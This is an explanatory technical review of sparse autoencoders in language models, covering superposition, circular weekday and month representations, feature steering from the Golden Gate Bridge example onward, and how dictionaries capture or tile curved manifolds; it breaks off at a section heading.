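# Sparse autoencoder features as low-dimensional manifolds in language models, and whether they can steer generated output

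## What sparse autoencoder features, manifolds and steering are

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or the Chinese language. Researchers use them to describe what a model represents as it processes text. They also use them for steering, which means strengthening or weakening chosen directions while the model runs to change what it writes.

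Both uses usually assume that one direction represents one concept, but some concepts don't fit this assumption well. For example, the days of the week form a cycle, and in several models their activations lie roughly on a circle, which no single direction can describe. A curved set like this is called a manifold.

### The residual stream and the linear representation hypothesis

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, which *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes as a direct path from input to output that every block reads from and writes to. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, the stream has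 2,560 numbers per token and runs through 34 layers. The model predicts the next token from the stream's final state, so an edit at a middle layer can change all later computation, including the prediction.

The standard account of what these vectors hold is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, break it into two claims: an activation decomposes into separately understandable parts, and each part corresponds to a direction. If concept $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has the direction $w_i$, the activation is

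$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + \dots$$

The best-known support for the idea that concepts lie along directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". An engineering argument also supports it. Neural networks compute mostly with linear maps, so a layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction, and would need several steps otherwise.

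The name "linear representation hypothesis" covers more than one claim. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that concepts add up as directions from the claim that a later layer can recover them with a linear map. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

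A space of 2,560 dimensions has only 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model uses directions that are almost perpendicular, and the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active concept also looks like a faint trace of several others, which is called interference.

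Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to represent five inputs in two dimensions. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so an input at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can tolerate this overlap only because two inputs are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

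### The autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of very many, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

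Here $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, measures how strongly feature $i$ fires, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and it is much larger than the dimension of $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for using features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{(sparsity penalty)}$$

Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for. Afterwards, a person or, more often, another language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and proposes a label. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a feature, which is a number that the network computes, and a concept, which is a quality, stated in words, that a text has or lacks. The distinction is useful because a feature may not match the concept in its label, so the label needs to be tested.

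Designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty:

- ReLU autoencoders set negative values to zero and pay a penalty on the sum of the feature activations (the L1 norm), which pushes weak activations down to nothing.
- TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, so the experimenter fixes the number of active features in advance.
- JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature, pass values above it unchanged, set values below it to zero, and pay for the number of active features (the L0 norm).
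- Matryoshka autoencoders add a demand to one of these rules: the first $m$ features must rebuild the activation by themselves, for several values of $m$.

The Matryoshka requirement influences where in the dictionary each concept is placed, but does not by itself limit how many features fire. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the result as a set of nested dictionaries, each a complete autoencoder of its own size. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this arrangement encourages early features to become general and later ones to specialise. A drawback of the L1 penalty is that it discourages features from firing strongly as well as from firing at all. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that TopK and JumpReLU better separate whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires.

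No autoencoder rebuilds its input exactly, and the missing part matters a good deal when someone edits the model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. Results for smaller open models are similar. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two published autoencoders for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. One left 23% of the variance unexplained with an average of 38 active features, and the other left 19% unexplained with 76.

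### Manifolds and the weekday circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months, such as when working out which day is two days after Monday.

An idealised version is easy to write down. Number the days from 0 to 6 and give day $k$ the angle $\theta = 2\pi k/7$. Its activation, leaving aside everything else in the text, is then

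$$x(\theta) = c + r\,(\cos\theta \; u + \sin\theta \; v)$$

where $c$ is the centre of the circle, $r$ its radius, and $u$ and $v$ two perpendicular directions. One number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on the circle, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane, so its ambient dimension is 2. The residual stream around it may have thousands of dimensions, which changes neither figure.

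The circle is partly compatible with the linear picture. It lies in the span of two ordinary directions, and a linear readout can single out Wednesday, because each of the seven points lies further out in its own direction than the other six do. But a single direction no longer corresponds to a single concept, since neither $u$ nor $v$ has a particular meaning and no point on the circle is "more weekday" than another. Distance is also meaningful, since Tuesday lies nearer to Wednesday than to Friday. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only about 0.22 of the radius from the centre, well away from any day.

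Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds. This covers both cases, because a single direction is the simplest manifold. They plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as age, temperature, weekday and colour, and found smooth curved shapes. When they moved an activation step by step from the average for one value towards the average for another, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly. This is better evidence than the plots that the model uses these shapes, because a shape in a plot might have no effect on what the model does.

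The same authors acknowledge that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The strict mathematical definition requires a smooth continuum, but the seven weekdays supply only seven clusters of points, which leaves open whether real activations ever fall on the arcs between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines the possibility that a point that seems to sit between two days may be one day's usual point, shifted sideways by the surrounding text. To test this, the study takes tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday, puts each of the seven days in the final position in turn, and subtracts the average of the seven resulting activations, which removes any shift they share. The paper's title suggests that it favours this explanation over a continuous ring. For weekdays, then, the evidence for a roughly circular order is stronger than the evidence for a continuous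 ring. The case for a true curve probably has to come from quantities such as temperature or age, which do have values in between.

### Two ways to steer with a feature

The simpler method adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features active on the faulty answer, found one that tracks Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. This is a single chosen case, so it gives little evidence of how often the method works.

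The other method is clamping, which holds the feature at a fixed value $c$ whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the reconstruction and what the reconstruction misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then replace $f_i(x)$ by $c$, decode again, and add $e$ back:

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i + e = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

As the right-hand side shows, adding back the error term $e$ cancels the reconstruction, so the edit moves the activation along only one direction. Clamping a feature to the value it already has then changes nothing, as it should. Without $e$, the same edit would replace the activation with its imperfect reconstruction and lose perhaps a fifth or a third of the variance. Any change in the output could then come from that loss rather than from the feature.

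Qian and Scherrer (2026) point out in *Language Defaults Before Content* that editing features does not change the error term $e$, which is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Clamping a feature to zero therefore may not erase its concept, because part of the concept may remain in $e$.

Clamping a feature to $c$ is the same as adding $c\,d_i$ on tokens where the feature is inactive. Where the feature is already active, addition adds to its existing contribution, while clamping raises or lowers its activation to $c$. Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because the units differ. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest activation they saw in training data, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen clamp Gemma 2 features to raw values between 100 and 575.

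### From the Golden Gate Bridge to public suites

Feature steering became widely known in May 2024 through a Claude 3 Sonnet feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature fired on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

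Templeton and colleagues also experimented with a feature for errors in code. Clamping it to three times its maximum activation made the model invent an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, the model ignored a real bug and printed the result the program would have given without it. Useful settings were mostly between minus ten and ten times the maximum, often outside the range the feature reached on ordinary text. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token endlessly. The researchers suspected that they needed such extreme values because they changed only one feature, while in ordinary text several related features would be active together. They did not rigorously compare feature steering with other methods. Later researchers did, and prompting outperformed sparse autoencoders on the AxBench benchmark.

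Claude's weights are private, so most of the work since then relies on autoencoders that others have published for open models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main suites, all of which cover every layer, and adds one for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

| Suite | Language models | Parts of each layer | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
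| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct suite | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |

Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and the MLP, to the residual stream. Gemma Scope 2 covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with Matryoshka training and dictionaries of up to a million features. Qwen-Scope covers seven models with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 may fire at once. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team behind that suite says it has nonetheless given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

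Because the dictionaries are public, anyone can use them to study two questions. The first is whether features, singly or in groups, form the manifolds on which the activations seem to lie. A dictionary might capture a curve with a small fixed group of features, tile it with features that each cover a stretch, or spread it across many redundant ones. The second is whether turning features up or down gives real control over what a model writes without disrupting the rest of the text too much. Bhalla and colleagues think the answers are linked. In their view, steering with one feature is often brittle because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

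## How a dictionary of directions can represent a curve

The number of features required to represent a curve depends on its shape, which in turn depends on why the model represents the concept as a curve. Some researchers attribute the curvature to the statistics of text, others to what later layers must compute.

### Why a model would bend a concept

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from how often words appear near each other. April and May appear together more often than April and October do. After adjusting for how common each word is, the rate depends almost entirely on the gap between the two months, so shifting both months by the same amount leaves it nearly unchanged. This property is called translation symmetry.

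This symmetry has a geometric consequence in word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from such co-occurrences alone. These models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a table of normalised co-occurrences. For the twelve months, translation symmetry makes each row of the table a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. If $t$ is a month's position in the year, from 0 to 1, its vector is proportional to

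$$\big(a_1\cos 2\pi t,\; a_1\sin 2\pi t,\; a_2\cos 4\pi t,\; a_2\sin 4\pi t,\;\dots\big)$$

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle, and later pairs add faster, smaller ripples. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, also with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time, which gives $a_n^2 \propto 1/(1+\pi^2\sigma^2n^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how slowly it falls. With many evenly spaced words, this formula puts at most about 61% of the variance in the plane of the circle and the rest in the ripples.

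Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-to-month entries from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 Wikipedia words, and embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out "May", which has other meanings.) They attribute this to the time of year affecting many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", so that the months' links to those words preserve the circle. They prove their results only for word embeddings, although the predicted shapes also match what they measured in large language models.

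Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion by studying compression. Overlap between directions can help when inputs are correlated, whereas any overlap did harm in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, where the inputs were independent. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on twelve variables whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the variables in a circle. With six to ten it used pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each variable its own perpendicular direction. They then used 1,000 dimensions to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. The months again formed a circle, with "Christmas" aligned with December, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Tight compression and weight decay, a standard training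 penalty on large weights, both favoured such arrangements.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that bending the curve lets a linear map compute more functions of a concept. Suppose a concept such as temperature takes values $z$ between 0 and 1. If the model stores only $z$, a linear map can compute "hotter" or "colder" but cannot single out mild weather, because its output only rises or only falls with $z$. If the model also stores $z^2$, a linear map can compute $z - z^2$, which peaks in the middle. Each higher power the model stores adds to the functions a linear map can compute and bends the curve into another dimension. This argument is plausible, but they did not test whether models bend curves for this reason.

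The researchers tested whether distance along a curve matches distance between values. If the cosine similarity of nearby points depends only on how far apart their values are, then the two distances must be proportional. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the points lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were spaced further apart. Measuring the years on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, gave a correlation of 0.99 between the two distances. The researchers chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.99 would otherwise be. The weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B also bend through a third dimension, which a flat plot hides. A flat circle is therefore a simplification, and real curves probably need more features.

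### Sums of manifolds and what it means to capture one

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{j\in S} m_j, \qquad m_j \in \mathcal{M}_j$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds relevant to the text, and $m_j$ is a point on manifold $\mathcal{M}_j$. A sentence about a cold Tuesday in March would contribute one point on the temperature curve, one on the weekday circle and one on the month circle. Each manifold lies in a flat space of dimension $k_j$, its ambient dimension. This model is offered as a case precise enough to reason about, with no claim that networks obey it. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that an autoencoder that switches whole groups of directions on and off together is the natural match for such data.

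An ordinary sparse autoencoder has only single directions, so it can represent a manifold only through several of them. In the definition of Bhalla and colleagues, it captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ of ambient dimension $k$, to precision $\varepsilon$, if some fixed set $S^*$ of at most $k$ features satisfies

$$\Big\lVert m - \sum_{i\in S^*} f_i(m)\,d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}$$

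The same few features must work everywhere on the manifold. Their activations then serve as coordinates, and they change smoothly as the point moves.

A dictionary that devotes more than $k$ features to the manifold can also represent it by shattering or dilution. In shattering, each feature fires on its own patch of the manifold, much as each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires in one part of a room. The number of features then grows with the size of the manifold and no longer depends on its ambient dimension. In dilution, several features fire at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve. The total number of features may be ten times the ambient dimension or more. All three arrangements can reconstruct the activation well, so a low reconstruction error does not show which one the dictionary uses.

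Bhalla and colleagues prove that storing landmark points along each curve, instead of directions, fails when an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. A landmark close to a real activation has to include every concept present, so it stands for something like "Tuesday in March" and lies far from the weekday circle. Covering every combination of seven days and twelve months would take 84 landmarks. Directions avoid this because their contributions add independently.

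### When recovery is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. They use the coherence $\mu$ of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions:

- Some $k$ decoder directions span exactly the flat space that holds the manifold.
- The coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$.
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$.

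An ideal sparse decoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the coherence must stay below 1/3, so the lines along any two directions in the dictionary must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For $k = 4$, the minimum angle is about 82 degrees. The condition fails if any two directions are near-duplicates.

The guarantee is also narrow. Its first condition assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary, so the theorem covers only whether the decoder will choose them over the others. The ideal decoder is a procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the part of the activation not yet accounted for, then refits the coefficients of all the directions picked so far. A trained encoder instead computes every feature activation in one pass, and it doesn't allow negative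 values, as orthogonal matching pursuit does.

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using a fast trained encoder instead of searching for the best sparse combination for each input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity must have this gap, even where exact recovery is possible. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's many outputs are all linear functions of a much shorter activation vector, so they cannot vary freely enough to match every sparse combination.

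A better encoder may not be enough, though. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary of a trained autoencoder but replaced its encoder with a separate search for each input. On synthetic data with new combinations of concepts, this search recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true dictionary but not with the learned one, because many of the learned directions were wrong. The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, and learning them seems to be the harder part. Each concept in these experiments was a single direction, and curves are unlikely to be easier to learn.

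### The circle worked by hand

Because activations cannot be negative, two directions can represent only the part of a unit circle centred on the origin that lies between them, which is less than half. If activations could be negative, two perpendicular directions would cover the whole circle.

Three directions at 120 degrees to each other are enough. They divide the circle into three wedges, and every point is a non-negative mix of the two directions on either side of it. A point at angle $\theta$ from $d_1$ towards $d_2$ is

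$$x = \frac{\sin(120^\circ-\theta)}{\sin 120^\circ}\,d_1 + \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin 120^\circ}\,d_2$$

Two features fire at a time, and both have activation 1 halfway between their directions. This solution uses three features, one more than the strict definition of capture allows for a circle. The recovery theorem doesn't cover it either, because directions 120 degrees apart have a cosine of −1/2, and its absolute value is above the theorem's limit of 1/3. Choosing three other directions in the plane wouldn't help, because among any three lines through a point, at least two are within 60 degrees of each other, which gives an absolute cosine of at least 1/2.

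An offset from the origin can remove the difficulty. Suppose all weekdays share a constant component perpendicular to the circle's plane. If this component is at least $\sqrt2$ times the circle's radius, three mutually perpendicular directions can represent every point on the circle with non-negative activations. In their proof, Bhalla and colleagues instead absorb offsets into the autoencoder's bias, but the bias is the same for every text, including texts that mention no weekday.

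The three-direction solution also illustrates the amortisation gap. In the formula above, a feature's activation dips to 1 at its own direction, from about 1.15 at 30 degrees to either side. A standard encoder can't produce this dip because it takes a linear function of its input and cuts off the low values, which gives each feature a single peak on the circle. The encoder can reconstruct the circle exactly from these three directions by setting feature $i$ to $\tfrac23(1+\cos\theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the point and $d_i$. But all three features are then active almost everywhere, so the code is less sparse than it could be.

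Sparsity also creates pressure to use more features. Suppose only one feature may fire per point, as with a very tight budget, and $n$ directions are evenly spaced around the circle. The best a feature can do for a point at angle $\delta$ from its direction is to rebuild the part along that direction, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. Averaged over the circle, the unexplained share of the variance is

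$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

If two neighbouring features can instead fire together, the reconstruction is exact with three or more directions. The sum of the activations still falls as $n$ grows, and so does an L1 penalty, which is proportional to that sum.

| Evenly spaced directions | Unexplained variance, one active | Average sum of activations, two active |
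|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.654 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 1.073 |
| 14 | 1.7% | 1.017 |
| 28 | 0.4% | 1.004 |

For a full circle, each extra feature brings some gain under either rule, but less than the one before. If weekday activations form only seven tight clusters, seven features can match them exactly and an eighth adds nothing.

Modell and colleagues conjecture that this pressure makes dictionary directions trace out a manifold. They also suspect that it causes much of what researchers call feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones.

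### When common curves take features from rare concepts

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed the tiling when they trained ReLU autoencoders, with an L1 penalty, on points from a circle. As they added features, the autoencoders covered the circle with narrower arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. They worry that a real dictionary might use up its features this way on common concepts and never represent rare ones.

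To study this, they treat training as a budgeting problem. Concept $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, and the loss on it is $L_i(n_i)$ if the dictionary gives it $n_i$ features. The autoencoder divides $N$ features among the concepts to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues accept that neither assumption is quite true of real models.

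If every concept is either present or absent, one feature can represent each concept completely. The best dictionary of $N$ features then has one feature for each of the $N$ most common concepts, and a dictionary twice as large represents twice as many concepts.

Curves change the plan because further features keep paying. Suppose frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more feature must bring the same gain wherever it goes, which gives

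$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the returns from adding features to each concept diminish quickly, and the number of concepts found still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most features go to common concepts, and the number of concepts found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation with $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts, even though only the most common concept was a manifold.

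A circle is probably not a problem, because its loss falls as $n^{-2}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so $\beta$ is about 2. Manifolds of higher intrinsic dimension are more of a concern because covering them takes many more tiles. In $D$ dimensions, tile width shrinks only as $n^{-1/D}$, and the squared error as $n^{-2/D}$. On the surfaces of spheres of dimension 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

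It is unclear whether real autoencoders meet the condition, because nobody knows either exponent. To estimate $\alpha$, the authors sorted the features of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on a log-log plot, which the authors read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. That reading is hard to follow, because the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, which is steeper than −1 for any positive $\alpha$. Tiling would also distort these frequencies. A more speculative estimate, based on the scaling laws of language models, gave values between 0.07 and 0.34.

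Their best evidence against the worry comes from letting the points vary in both direction and distance from the origin. On these thicker shapes, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Variation in distance seems realistic because a concept may be present more or less strongly, and researchers have seen such variation in real activations.

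Heavy tiling should also produce many decoder directions that are almost parallel. In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few features had a very close neighbour, though some dictionaries contained 10 to 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues checked these features in one dictionary and found that the neighbour had never fired in over 250 million tokens, so the two were not covering different parts of a curve. Many of the features in these pairs that did fire responded to single digits or letters, which the researchers could not explain. Heavy tiling therefore looks unlikely in these dictionaries, although they leave the question open.

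In a larger study, *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found evidence that geometry still affects how well dictionaries scale. They used 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to measure how quickly each layer's reconstruction improves as the dictionary grows, and they estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of each layer's activations. The geometry helped predict the rate of improvement, even after accounting for layer depth. However, most layers had only two dictionary sizes, so each rate was estimated from little data, and a correlation across layers cannot establish a cause. They therefore also trained autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds whose dimension and curvature they could set separately. In these tests, dimension determined how fast the error fell, consistent with the tile argument above, while curvature determined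 the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. These results concern each layer's activations as a whole, so they do not show whether any particular concept uses a disproportionate number of features.

### A test with known manifolds

Nobody knows the true manifolds in a real model, so Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from known ones. They made six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), for a total of 48 manifolds. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size so that large ones would not dominate the training, and placed each in a random flat subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each test point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise.

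They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once. To score how well an autoencoder captured each manifold, they selected the few decoder directions that best explained the manifold's true contribution, switched off all other features, and measured how much of that contribution the remaining ones reconstructed. The number of directions selected ranged from two below the manifold's ambient dimension to two above it.

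The score peaked when about four features could fire and fell on both sides. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes. With the tightest budget, features were shared widely among manifolds, and each manifold was shattered across unrelated groups of features. At intermediate budgets, a compact group of features captured each manifold by spanning it. With looser budgets, many redundant features fired at every point, which is dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from the company behind the study, instead places dilution between shattering and capture. That order describes how widely points share features, whereas the experiment varied how many features could fire.

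The peak at a budget of four is puzzling because the shapes have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so spanning four of them at once should take ten or eleven active features. A budget of four allows only one per shape. The score may be too high for such sparse codes. By the circle calculation, four directions that fire strictly one at a time already explain 82% of a circle's variance, and the scoring allows up to four features per circle. So a high score need not mean that a group fires together across the whole manifold, which is what capture is supposed to mean. Another measure in the same study, based on which features tend to fire together, separated the manifolds most cleanly at budgets of about 8 to 16, closer to the ten or eleven expected from the dimensions.

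The test is also easier than a real model in one respect. The ambient dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, so the 128-dimensional space has room for all of them, whereas a language model presumably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. In a real model, the best budget will probably still depend on the number and dimension of the manifolds present, but the specific value of four probably won't carry over. A real text will also mix concepts of very different dimensions, so a single budget is unlikely to suit them all. Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B.

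## Geometry found among the decoder directions

If a dictionary tiles a curve with features, those on neighbouring stretches should have similar decoder directions. Grouping similar directions might then reveal curves without choosing a concept in advance. Engels, Michaud and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Later studies have kept some of their conclusions and revised others.

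### Defining a two-dimensional concept

Any two unrelated quantities spread over a plane when plotted together, so a two-dimensional plot does not establish a two-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues therefore began by defining which representations really need several dimensions. They call these irreducible multi-dimensional features. They mean parts of a model's representation, though, and not units of an autoencoder, so "component" is a less confusing word. A component is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

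- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude may be an example.
- A share $w$ of the inputs has $b = 0$, and the distribution is a mixture of two pieces that do not overlap, $w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, where $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b=0$. Breed of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction and only one breed were active at a time.

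A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other and no straight line passes through more than two of its points. The coordinates are dependent because a given horizontal position allows at most two vertical ones.

Real activations are too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so the researchers replaced the conditions with two scores:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

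The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, so it is near zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An irreducible component should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

The mixture index barely distinguishes a ring from a set of clusters. An evenly filled ring would score about 22%, and seven tight clusters spaced around a circle would score about 29%. The strict definition does distinguish them. Seven isolated points are reducible because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the probability, so the weekday circle is irreducible under this definition only if activations also fall on the arcs between the days.

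### Clusters that trace circles

Engels and colleagues joined every pair of decoder directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a graph into groups. For each cluster, they ran the autoencoder on many activations, switched off every feature outside the cluster, and examined the shape formed by the resulting reconstructions.

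In GPT-2, the clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions of greatest variance after the first. The first component measured how strongly the concept was present and determined the circle's radius, so the shape across all three components was closer to a cone.

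Engels and colleagues had picked out these clusters by eye, so they checked whether they could have found them with the two scores. When they ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the scores, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Another way of combining the scores moved months down to 105th. The scores are therefore useful for narrowing a search, but many clusters that ranked as high had no obvious meaning. The team could not tell whether they had failed to interpret those clusters, whether most multi-dimensional components need more than two dimensions, whether the clustering was too weak, or whether few multi-dimensional components exist.

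*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the redundancy in such clusters. For each cluster of more than three directions, the study counted the dimensions needed to hold 80% of the variance. The median cluster had 2.18 directions per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. Mutually perpendicular directions would score about 1.25, so the clustered directions do share a smaller space, but the redundancy is moderate.

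Clustering by direction can also miss related features. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity is not always enough to identify the features that share a manifold, and *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it does not test whether two features fire on the same tokens.

### Whether models compute with the circles

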